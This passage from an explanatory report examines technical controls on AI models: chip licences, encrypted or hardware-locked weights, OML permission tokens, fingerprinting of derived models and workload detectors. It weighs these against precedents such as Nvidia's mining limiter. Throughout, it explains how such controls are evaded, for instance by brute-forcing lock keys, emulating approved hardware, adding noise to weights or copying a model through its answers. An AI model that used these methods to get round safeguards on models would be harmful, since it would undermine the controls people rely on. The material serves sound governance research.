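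Ansari replies that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. Tampering only has to cost ordinary evaders more than compliance would, and has to leave traces that inspectors can find when a state does it. Even a state could hardly edit thousands of chips one by one. This is a good answer for frontier training, which needs thousands of chips, but a weaker one for inference. The 60-gigabyte model from the earlier calculation fits in the memory of a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip, so somebody who wants to misuse it may need to tamper with only one chip.

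A thief who obtained the issuer's private key could sign valid licences for every chip that accepts its signatures, without touching any of them. The design stores the matching public key in memory that nobody can change. This stops the chip's owner from altering the key, but it also stops the issuer from replacing it after a theft.

Gomes reports a proposal to require signatures from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to activate them. A thief would then have to steal several keys.

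Sharing the keys is also the main reply to fears about state power. A government that can withhold licences could use that power against political opponents or foreign competitors. Gomes cites a warning that even allied countries might avoid chips that another state can switch off. He would require several governments to approve any restriction, along with tamper-evident logs, expiry dates for the rules, and formal seats for civil society groups. Petrie and colleagues likewise expect that rules needing the consent of several major states would be hard for one state to use for its own political ends.

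These replies depend on mechanisms that hardly exist. Ansari rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens when one signatory fails to respond. Ansari gives remote disablement the same rating for political feasibility, because many importing states would object. The safeguards that would make a chip licence acceptable are therefore less developed than the licence itself.

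Nvidia rejected the idea in an August 2025 company post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He wrote that Nvidia's chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and never should, since attackers could exploit them too. He distinguished these from optional tools that the customer controls, such as the feature for erasing a lost phone.

An expiring licence has no "off" command for an attacker to send, so it is not quite the switch Reber described. A thief with the signing key could permit computation but not stop it. But licences must be renewed, and if an attack or a political dispute kept the issuer from working for longer than the licences last, every chip that depended on it would slow down, including the hospital's. FlexHEG is more exposed to Reber's objection, because whoever controls its updates could introduce a rule that stops the chips. Its designers would publish the whole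 design for inspection, which would help people find hidden backdoors but would not prevent misuse of the official update process.

### What Congress was considering in December 2026

By early December 2026, three US bills on chips were close to passing, none of which would create an operating licence. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), published a day earlier, reported that the head of an AI safety advocacy group saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

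The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Only the Chip Security Act would require anything like a technical control. Under it, the Commerce Department would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options in the draft as facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips. To locate a chip by signal, a server at a known place sends it a fresh challenge and times the signed reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Several servers can narrow down the position. The method fails if the owner can copy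 the chip's private key to a chip elsewhere, so unlike a simple licence check, it depends on keeping that key secret.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

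Nvidia said on 30 November that it would itself require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland identifies the technology as Fleet Intelligence, software that can track the location of processors for US government audits.

The Chip Security Act would not let anyone switch off a chip found in a country where it isn't allowed, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and require each chip to verify its licence before going online.

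## The case for locking weights before they are released

Chip licences would take years to spread, and most proposals would not cover laptops. A developer that hasn't yet published its model could act sooner by distributing the weights in a locked form and keeping the means of unlocking them, much as a film studio does. This would not affect weights that are already public, such as those of gpt-oss-120b.

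The surest way to lock the weights is to keep them on the developer's own servers and let people send in questions. But some customers want the model on their own machines, often because privacy rules forbid them to send their data elsewhere. A developer could meet that demand while keeping the weights locked by encrypting them and running them in a protected part of the customer's machine, by tying them to particular chips, or by requiring the developer's permission for each use.

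### Only the answers have to leave the machine

A film's viewer has to receive the film itself, so recording one viewing yields a complete copy. A model's user needs only its answers, so the weights can stay in protected hardware, and reading an answer doesn't reveal them. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes, so 20 million answers would take up as much space as the 60-gigabyte model from the earlier calculation, and they still wouldn't contain its weights.

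That advantage depends on the user's machine hiding the weights from the user. On an ordinary phone, an app has to decrypt its model before using it, and a determined owner can then read the decrypted copy in memory.

### Encrypted weights in an enclave

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that even the computer's administrator cannot read or alter. On recent data-centre machines it can cover the graphics chip as well as the main processor.

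In a reference design from Nvidia, the model's provider encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer. The customer's machine starts an isolated virtual machine, which receives the key and decrypts the weights only after attestation shows that the hardware, the software and the state of the graphics chip are approved. The provider keeps control of the weights and the source code, while the customer controls the inputs, where the outputs go, and what anyone may log.

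This design is meant to protect the weights from the customer, or from whoever runs the customer's machines. Nvidia says the biggest risk for model providers is that the infrastructure's owner will steal the weights. According to Nvidia, customers can already run Google's closed Gemini models in their own data centres on chips with this protection.

The provider could also put a filter for harmful requests inside the enclave. The customer couldn't switch it off, because altered software would fail attestation and get no key.

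Encryption slows models somewhat, and benchmark results differ on how much, partly because they cover different kinds of work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested models on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, with the protection on and then off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used a single older H100, rented from Google, and sent requests to two models at a fixed rate. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also covers the H100. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested an H100 that had to keep swapping models in and out of memory.

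The table gives each loss as a share of normal output, so some figures are lower than the published ones, which were calculated by dividing by the slower speed.

| Benchmark | Work | Loss of output per second |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference, tuned software | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference, standard software | 30–40% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Inference on one type of chip, the H100 | 4–8% |
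| Wang and colleagues | Inference at a fixed request rate | 15% and 17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Inference with models swapped in and out | 31–41% |

The arithmetic runs at almost normal speed, and the delay comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that sends the graphics chip about 181 separate commands for each step of a model's work. With the protection on, each command took about 12 millionths of a second longer, and a step took 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the whole step into one recorded command, the slowdown fell to 4%. Swapping models is slow because the machine has to encrypt and decrypt the weights each time it loads them.

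Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they assumed the enclave was secure. Wang and colleagues did not test it either, and ran their machine with Secure Boot off. The enclave's security matters because a single theft could put readable copies of the weights into circulation, as with films.

### Weights tied to particular chips

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case in which a model's weights leak. One of Meta's Llama models leaked in 2023, although Meta had restricted access to it. The paper aims to make a leaked copy useless, or at least inconvenient, on any hardware except the kind the developer chose. It assumes an attacker who has the locked weights and knows the model's structure but lacks the right hardware.

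A "hard lock" scrambles the weights with a key derived from a measurable characteristic of the chip, such as the number of clock cycles it takes to add numbers repeatedly. The program runs the additions, turns the count into a key, and unscrambles the weights as it loads them. On a small image classifier, the right key restored the original accuracy of 95.4%, while a wrong key gave 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories. Unscrambling took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time, and the model then ran at full speed.

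An attacker without the chip can try every possible count. The count has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, and the basic method takes 0.3 seconds per guess on this small model, so trying them all would take about three and a half days of processor time. Real weights tend to cluster around zero, while a wrong guess normally produces evenly spread numbers that the attacker can reject at once. Clifford and colleagues improved the method so that wrong guesses also produce numbers that look like real weights, and the attacker has to run the model to test each one. This raises the total to about 16 days, and they expect a much greater effect with larger models.

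The larger problem is that the count is hard to keep secret. Two Nvidia cards, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, produce the same count, so anyone who owned either card could measure it and post it online. A better key could come from the pattern that a chip's memory cells happen to settle into when it powers up. This pattern has more than 256 bits, too many to guess, and can identify a single chip, but according to Clifford and colleagues it requires firmware support that is missing. Even with that support, the owner of the approved chip might copy the unscrambled weights from its memory, and preventing this would also require an enclave.

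A soft lock lets the model run elsewhere but makes it slower or less accurate. One version targets quantisation. The developer trains the model further to minimise this total:

total loss = loss in the approved format + λ × (5 − loss in the other format)²

Loss measures error, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The total is lowest when the model does well in the approved number format and its loss in the other format is close to 5, which is very poor. One image classifier scored 90% in a 16-bit format and only 18% after conversion to 8-bit integers. The method failed between two different 8-bit formats. Accuracy in the approved format fell from 88% to 47%, and accuracy in the other was only 6 points lower.

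If this worked on large language models, it could keep them from running on small machines. An 8-billion-weight model fits easily on a laptop at 4 bits per weight, but at 16 bits it would need 16 gigabytes, which is all the memory many laptops have.

An attacker can get around a soft lock by mimicking the approved hardware in software. This roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights, which is a nuisance for a company serving many customers but bearable for one patient user. Retraining removed some of the locks, and so did adding random noise to the weights, which takes far less computation. Clifford and colleagues say that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own, and they intend them as an addition to encryption.

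### Permission for every question

OML, short for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", is an attempt to combine a file that anyone can download with an owner who controls its use. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, describe the ideal version:

1. The user's machine computes a short digest of the question and sends it to the model's owner.
2. If the owner approves, it signs the digest and returns the signature as a permission token.
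3. The user runs the model locally on the question and the token together. With a valid token the model answers normally, and without one its output is useless.

The question never has to leave the user's machine. But an owner who sees only a digest can't tell what the user is asking, so the owner can count requests or cut off a customer but can't refuse a particular harmful question.

The attacker here has the complete file, can inspect and change any part of it, and can obtain a limited number of authorised answers. The attacker would simply delete an ordinary check at the start of the program. The designers therefore need to mix the check so thoroughly into the model's calculations that removing it would ruin the model.

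Nobody has a way to lock weights that is both fast and secure. Obfuscation, which makes a program hard to understand, adds almost no delay, but Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to undo it eventually. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an answer that only the owner can decrypt. It is provably secure under standard assumptions, but it often makes the computation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. An answer that took ten seconds would take about three hours to twelve days.

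An enclave is much faster. Cheng and colleagues thought it impractical for large models because graphics chips with enclaves were not yet on sale, but they are now. Their other reservations still apply: users must trust the hardware maker, and researchers have found a number of flaws in enclaves over the years.

OML 1.0, the version they built, does not lock the weights. The owner trains the model to give distinctive answers to secret questions, then releases the weights in readable form. Companies that offer the model to the public promise to report every use. Inspectors pose as customers and ask the secret questions, and a company that returns a secret answer without having reported the question pays a penalty. If a company hides 5% of its uses, inspectors who ask 100 of these questions will catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

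In slides on the project, Cheng acknowledges that OML 1.0 detects violations only after they happen, misses private use, and cannot revoke access once someone has it. These are the same problems that ordinary public weights already have when a model is dangerous.

### Copying a model through its answers

A lock on the weights leaves the answers readable, and a customer can use them to train another model. Cheng and colleagues prove that an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers can reproduce the original under any OML scheme. They also give a number of answers that is enough:

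N = C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here ε is the average error the attacker will accept, δ is the chance the attempt fails, d measures the complexity of the family of models the attacker searches, and C is a constant. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of answers. The proof assumes that the family of models includes the original and that the attacker always finds the best fit, which may be very hard in practice for a large model.

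Cheng and colleagues conclude that owners should cap the number of answers below a limit of this kind. Such a cap would offer limited reassurance, because the proof shows that N answers are enough, but not that fewer would fail. An attacker who starts from a good public model also has less to learn, and several customers could pool their answers.

The owner can also make copying expensive. Cheng and colleagues calculate the cost of copying a model with only some layers locked as the price per answer times the number of answers, plus the cost of training. At a tenth of a cent each, a million answers would cost $1,000. The owner could charge more, but honest customers would pay the higher price too.

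An imitator is still likely to be a worse copy of a model than a recording is of a film, since it may do badly on subjects the attacker never asked about. This gives a company's investment some protection, but is less helpful when the concern is one dangerous skill, because an attacker can limit the questions to that skill unless a filter blocks them.

### What users give up

People value public weights because they can inspect them, change them, run them on any suitable machine they own, and keep using them whatever happens to the developer. Locking the weights takes away much of this. Outside researchers can't examine locked weights for hidden faults. A provider could allow fine-tuning inside an enclave but would decide which kinds. It could also stop issuing keys or tokens, or go out of business.

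Independence matters most to the countries Gomes has in mind, which can't train their own models. They can run smaller open models on conventional servers and adapt them to local needs, but a model that runs only in an enclave on a recent data-centre chip is of little use to them.

The effect on privacy is less clear. Cheng and colleagues say in one of their comparisons that enclaves protect users' data, and in another that they don't. An enclave can hide the data from whoever runs the machine, but the user must also trust the provider's program, whose code may be secret. Nvidia's design addresses this by giving the customer control over outputs and logs.

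Clifford and colleagues accept that their locks could shut out people with few resources, but reply that locks could also allow offline use of models that people previously could not obtain. Cheng and colleagues make a similar case for hospitals and banks, which could run a strong model without sending patient records or transactions to an outside company. The user would also hold a fixed copy, whereas the owner of an online model can change it without telling users. Google Cloud likewise says that organisations that must keep data on their own premises have been unable to use the latest AI.

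These are good replies if the developer would otherwise keep the model on its own servers, but they don't help much if it would otherwise publish the weights. In the slides, Cheng concludes that it is not practical for model creators to sacrifice so much flexibility and speed, or to demand special hardware, for OML.

### When another developer publishes

A pirate who wants a particular film won't settle for another, and the studio is that film's only lawful source. But someone who wants help breaking into computers will use any model that is good enough.

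In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that it claimed rivalled the leading closed systems, even though export controls restricted its access to chips. Gomes concludes from this that one country acting alone is unlikely to contain such models. If nine leading developers locked their weights and a tenth published a comparable model openly, people would download the open one. The nine locks would then mostly protect their owners' revenue, apart from any delay they had gained.

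## Can a device recognise a public model after it has been changed?

If even one developer publishes a capable model openly, locks on other models make little difference, and a block has to find the open model on the machines that run it. "Recognising a model" can mean three different tasks:

- **Matching an exact file:** checking whether a file is identical, bit for bit, to one on a list.
- **Identifying descendants:** working out whether somebody made a model by altering a listed one.
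- **Recognising a kind of computation:** telling whether a chip is training a model, running one, or doing something else.

A device can easily recognise an exact copy of a public model, but small changes to the weights can defeat the match. Researchers who have the full weights can very reliably identify a model's descendants, meaning the models derived from it, and simple sensors can distinguish training from inference. Blocking a public model is harder because the chip must identify descendants from the computation it is running.

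### The same function in a different file

A file hash almost never produces a false match. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that an unrelated file matches a particular listed one is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A hosting site can therefore use hashes to find unchanged copies of a model it has taken down when someone uploads them again.

But a hash depends on how the file is arranged as well as on what the model does. Take the four-weight layer from the earlier example, which turns the input (4, 1) into 7 and 5. Add one more step that multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 2, then adds the results. Engineers call the two numbers in the middle hidden units. Now swap them, and move each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it:

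| | Original file | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into the first hidden unit | 2, −1 | 0.5, 3 |
| Weights into the second hidden unit | 0.5, 3 | 2, −1 |
| Weights from the hidden units to the output | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Hidden units for the input (4, 1) | 7, 5 | 5, 7 |
| Output | 1 × 7 + 2 × 5 = 17 | 2 × 5 + 1 × 7 = 17 |

The outputs are the same for every input because the network adds the same products in a different order. The file now lists the six weights in a new order, so its hash is different. In a large network, the new order of addition can cause tiny rounding differences in the outputs.

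Twenty hidden units can be arranged in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and real layers have thousands of units, so nobody could list a hash for every order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes the same symmetry in a type of layer that many language models use.

A device could undo the swap by sorting the units into a standard order before it computes the hash. That works only if every weight keeps its exact value, and most people who adapt a model change the values.

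### What ordinary changes preserve

The common ways to adapt a model all change its hash but leave much of the original in place.

| Change | What it alters | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to another file format | The layout of the file | Every weight, unless the tool also quantises them |
| Quantisation | Most weights, by a small amount | The pattern of the weights and most of the model's ability |
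| Fine-tuning | Some or all weights, usually by a small amount | Most of the internal arrangement |

The internal arrangement is the most useful of these for identifying a model. A developer training a model from scratch starts with random weights, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated arrangements of hidden units, even if they learn from the same text. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights instead.

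*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) explains why a model keeps its parent's arrangement of hidden units through further training. Training adjusts the weights in directions that reduce the model's errors. Rearranging the hidden units doesn't change those errors, so training does not push the model towards a new arrangement. The argument is exact only under idealised conditions, which AdamW, a common training method, doesn't fully meet. The paper's test still worked on models trained on trillions of additional tokens (words or word fragments).

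### Comparing two sets of weights

A model fingerprint is a trait that a changed model inherits from the original. An examiner can take a fingerprint from a model that is already public, whereas the developer has to embed a watermark before release. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) identify this as the main advantage of fingerprints over watermarks in *SoK*, a survey of the field.

Zhu and colleagues pair each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. They measure similarity with the cosine, which is 1 for two lists of weights in exactly the same proportions and close to 0 for most unrelated long lists. Suppose fine-tuning changes the first unit in the small network from (2, −1) to (2.1, −1). Its cosine with the original unit is 0.9998, and its cosine with the other unit, (0.5, 3), is −0.28. Unit 1 in a fine-tuned model therefore usually pairs with the parent's unit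 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, while the pairs in unrelated models fall in random order. The test calculates the probability of getting such an orderly result by chance.

Researchers tried the test on 21 public models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with extremely small probabilities of a chance match. One of the related models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

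This version assumes that nobody has reordered the units, so Zhu and colleagues built another without that assumption. In these models every hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and moving a unit means moving both. The improved test matches units between the two models twice, once using the values each set produces, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It also identified all 69 related pairs of models, and it kept working after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

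To check for false alarms, researchers trained two models of the same design on the same data from different random starting points. The improved test gave p-values, the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were unrelated, between 0.027 and 0.81 at different stages of training. The lowest would wrongly count as a match at a 5% threshold. Examiners can set a far stricter threshold because related models give p-values that are practically zero.

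Zhang and Goldstein's test, MDIR, doesn't need to run the model at all. It starts with the embeddings, a table that gives each token its own list of numbers. A program finds the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's, then finds the reordering of positions closest to that rotation. The closeness is a score c, which reaches n, the length of each list, when the match is perfect. The probability of such a score by chance is at most about:

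p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! is the number of possible reorderings, and it corrects for the program having picked the best one. If n is 1,024, a score of 100 is no evidence of a relationship, because the formula gives a number above 1. A score of 410 gives a probability of roughly 1 in 10^33,900. The calculation assumes that the rotation between two unrelated models is random, and Zhang and Goldstein give a justification for this.

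They also added random noise to the embeddings of a small model. When the noise was as large as the weights, the model's score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 50% to 27%, close to guessing, but the match stayed at 99.8% of its maximum. They concede that some combinations of changes might still evade their method.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measure how the calculation develops from layer to layer. They give the model 200 test sentences and record how much each layer changes the model's internal list of numbers, relative to the size of that list:

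ρ = length of the change ÷ length of the list before the change

If a layer turns (3, 4) into (3, 5), the list had length 5 and the change has length 1, so ρ, the ratio of the change to the list, is 0.2. The fingerprint, called TrFP, also includes the change in ρ from the previous layer and how far the list has moved since the start. Reordering the numbers changes none of these lengths, so a layer that turns (4, 3) into (5, 3) also gives 0.2. TrFP takes up only about 0.3 megabytes.

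The next table compares results from two collections of models. Tang and colleagues used 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions. Zhang and Goldstein used LeaFBench, Shao and colleagues' benchmark, which has 149 model instances and covers 13 kinds of modification.

| Reported by | Test and trait | Related models detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
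| Tang and colleagues | TrFP, changes from layer to layer | 100% (98 of 98 pairs) | 0% (0 of 672 pairs) |
| Tang and colleagues | ICS, weights | 93.9% | 0% |
| Tang and colleagues | REEF, internal representations | 100% | 100% |
| Zhang and Goldstein | MDIR, weights | 100% | Fixed at 1% |
| Zhang and Goldstein | HuRef, weights | 94.3% | Fixed at 1% |
| Zhang and Goldstein | REEF, internal representations | 63.4% | Fixed at 1% |

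REEF's results depend heavily on the similarity threshold. Tang and colleagues counted any similarity of 0.5 or more as a match, and at that level REEF flagged every unrelated pair. They found that unrelated language models come to represent text in similar ways as they train. Seven unrelated models had an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the same designs with random weights. A stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms but also misses many real descendants.

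Even TrFP's perfect result leaves some doubt. A test with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.4% would have about a 7% chance of raising no false alarms in 672 independent comparisons. These comparisons were also not independent, because all the models came from seven families.

Results also vary with the kind of model and the kind of change. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) examined 76 derived models using a trait linked to how models refuse requests, and found that quantised versions stayed closest to their originals. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that tests built for text models were much worse at identifying models that also handle other media, such as images.

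A more basic problem for a block is that a fingerprint shows which model another descends from, not whether it is dangerous. If somebody fine-tunes a harmless public model to help with weapons, a fingerprint of the dangerous version would probably also match the harmless original and everyone else's adaptations of it. MDIR can't yet tell which of three related models are the closest relatives. Conversely, a new model trained from scratch on the dangerous model's answers might have the same skill but inherits no weights, and Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent.

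### What an examiner has and a chip lacks

These tests suit an examiner who has a copy of the suspect model and plenty of time, such as an expert in a copyright dispute. Zhu and colleagues used their test to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2. A hosting site could test uploads the same way, since it holds the complete files.

In such cases, someone already suspects a particular model. Shao and colleagues note that this kind of auditing generally doesn't cover how suspicious models are found, and that similar performance may be enough to raise suspicion. A chip that enforced a block would have to screen every job, with much less information about each one than an auditor has.

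The examiner has whole matrices and knows which layer each belongs to. A chip receives instructions and blocks of numbers, because programs cut large matrices into pieces that fit its fastest memory. If several chips share a large model, no single chip holds all of it. The guarantee processor proposed for FlexHEG could read everything entering one chip, but it would have to reassemble the matrices before comparing them with anything.

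An examiner can also choose the model's inputs, whereas a chip normally processes only what the user enters. Tang and colleagues assume that an attacker doesn't know their test sentences. A device could store those sentences and run the test itself, but then every device would contain the same secret, a weakness that watermark detectors share.

A computer would have time to run MDIR once when it loads a model, but not for every model on the list each time a block of numbers arrives. The slowest step takes up to about n³ operations, where n is the length of the list of numbers for each token. If n is 4,096, that is about 69 billion operations, or about 4,096 times the work of passing one input through a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

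A check therefore works best when a program loads the model, while the arrays are complete and still have names. But the owner of an ordinary computer chooses that program. None of these papers tests whether a chip could identify a model without relying on the program.

Examiners who can only send questions to a model identify it somewhat less reliably than those who have its weights. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that one such test detected 94.4% of Llama-3-8B's descendants after further training and 83.3% after quantisation, with no false alarms. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that outputs are a less stable basis for identification than weights, partly because models answer with some randomness. Such tests could reveal a forbidden model behind a commercial service, but an inspector can't send questions to a model on a private computer.

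### Recognising the kind of work

Training and inference load a chip differently. In training, the chip regularly pauses its heavy calculation to update the weights. This step depends more on memory than on arithmetic, and the chip's power use briefly drops.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other workloads, such as non-AI programs and an idle chip. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it.

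Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training without a probe. They used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, sampled once a second. Across nine types of chip, their software detected 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Software trained on one data-centre chip was more than 90% accurate on the others. When they trained it on a consumer card, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%.

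Neither method identifies a particular model. The success with unfamiliar models suggests that the software has learned features of training that are common across models, which don't help distinguish one model from another. The 21 models in Zhu and colleagues' comparison all have the same design, so a chip running any of them performs much the same sequence of operations with different numbers. Their power use during inference would probably look very similar.

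More sensitive measurements might reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover a neural network's design and even its weights. But having every chip check its own computations for models derived from a listed one would be much harder than recovering weights in a laboratory.

An inspector could instead check the work against what the operator has declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares this approach with a classifier that learns from labelled examples of training. The approach resembles an allow-list, since the inspector needs examples of the permitted job but not of every forbidden one. It could suit a data centre whose operator has agreed to inspection, but a person running a model at home has made no declaration to check against.

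### What Rice's theorem rules out

A mathematical objection to all such detectors comes from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property that depends on what a program computes, rather than how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. "Gives the same outputs as model M" is a property of this kind.

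The proof works by contradiction. Suppose someone had a perfect detector for M. For any program A, they could write a new program that first runs A and then, if A finishes, runs M. The new program behaves like M only if A finishes, so the detector would reveal whether A finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

The theorem rules out only a detector that handles every possible program, always gives an answer, and never makes a mistake. It does not show that blocking a model is mathematically impossible, as people sometimes conclude. A detector can still be useful if it makes some mistakes, or if it answers "don't know" and passes the case to a person. The same theorem applies to antivirus software, which still catches a great deal of malicious code.

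The theorem also assumes that programs may run forever with unlimited memory. Real jobs have limited memory, and one pass through an ordinary neural network takes a number of steps that an engineer can calculate beforehand. The theorem does not apply to comparing two given matrices, which a computer can always finish. It gives no estimate of how often a detector used to block a public model would be wrong.

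### False alarms among a million jobs

Even a small error rate matters when a detector checks many jobs and few of them are forbidden. Suppose people run 1,000,000 jobs, of which 1,000 use a forbidden model. The detector catches 99% of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

correct alarms = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

false alarms = 999,000 × 0.001 = 999

The detector classifies about 99.9% of the jobs correctly, but just over half of its alarms are false. If only 10 of the million jobs were forbidden, it would catch about 10 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so 99% of its alarms would be false.

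At Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the 999,000 permitted jobs would produce about 30,600 false alarms. Their software detects training, not forbidden models, and an operator could lower its false-alarm rate by letting it miss more cases. But the rate gives some idea of how far a good workload detector is from the 0.1% in the example.

The harm also depends on what happens after an alarm. If the chip only reports the job, an examiner could compare its weights with those of the forbidden model. A test as accurate as MDIR might clear nearly all of the 999 jobs, but their owners would have to hand over weights that may be confidential. If the chip stops the job, the owner has to prove it was harmless before continuing. The detector might also flag the same harmless program every time it runs, so a few users would suffer most of the errors.

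### Two detectors in the field

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, wanted players to detect watermarks in songs. In September 2000 it released music samples with four candidate watermarks and invited anyone to remove them within about three weeks. That autumn a team led by Edward Felten of Princeton University announced that it had defeated all four. SDMI disputed the claim, but in May 2001 it said its members had not agreed on any technology to adopt and suspended the work.

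Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining is a closer precedent for blocking AI models because it acted on a kind of computation rather than a file. Miners earned the cryptocurrency Ethereum by using graphics cards to repeat a particular calculation. In 2021 they were buying cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers, so Nvidia introduced Lite Hash Rate, which detected the calculation and slowed the card down.

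Nvidia soon mistakenly released a driver without the limiter. A mining program later got cards back to 70% of full speed, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. In May 2022, NiceHash released a full bypass for most affected cards, but not for two models with a newer version of the limiter. The bypass raised the RTX 3080 Ti's speed from about 80 million calculations a second to over 110 million, according to Cibean's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*.

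Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the mining limiter from its RTX 30-series graphics cards the next month. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) measured an RTX 3080 Ti mining a closely related currency at 75 million calculations a second before the removal and 103 million after.

For about a year, the limiter made Ethereum mining less profitable on the affected cards. In PC Gamer's test, the limited card ran at 73% of full speed. At that rate, a card that would have paid for itself in 12 months would have taken about 16 and a half, ignoring electricity costs. That could have put off some buyers, but the limiter did not slow mining of several other currencies.

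The limiter's effect on the supply of cards is harder to judge. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) concluded that it had not helped, and attributed the drop in card prices to falling cryptocurrency prices and the end of Ethereum mining. Nobody can observe how many more cards miners would have bought without the limiter, so it may have helped modestly in its first year.

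### Why inference is a harder target than mining

Ethereum mining was in some ways an ideal target for a detector. Every miner had to perform the same calculation exactly, because the network rejected wrong results. People who run a language model, however, can alter its weights and accept slightly different answers.

Nvidia also wanted to slow mining without slowing games, which are quite different work. A gamer lost nothing if the card was bad at mining. But people who buy a chip for AI want it to run models, so a block on one public model has to let other models run normally, including those with the same design.

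Inference, unlike mining, requires weights that contain evidence of which models the current one was derived from, and those weights have to remain available for as long as somebody uses the model. A device that could read the complete weights would therefore have better evidence than Nvidia's mining limiter had. Without that access, a chip could probably distinguish inference from a computer game, but it would have little basis for distinguishing a forbidden model from similar permitted ones.

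## Can enough devices be made to obey?

Even a perfect detector for forbidden models would work only on devices that contain it. Biddle and colleagues described mandatory watermark detection as an attempt to deprive file sharers of devices that would play their copies. Legislators, regulators and film companies each tried to get such controls into consumer products.

A rule for new chips could probably cover most of the world's AI computing power within several years of the first compliant chip going on sale. But it would miss much of the hardware one person needs to run a model, because a small model runs on a laptop and even a very large one can run on a server without an AI chip.

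### The Hollings bill

The broadest attempt was Senator Hollings's U.S. Senate bill, the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002). It would have barred manufacturers, importers and shops from selling any "digital media device" that did not contain and use a standard security technology to carry out copyright owners' instructions about their works. According to the bill's findings, compulsion was needed because existing agreements between companies did not stop anyone from making devices without such technology.

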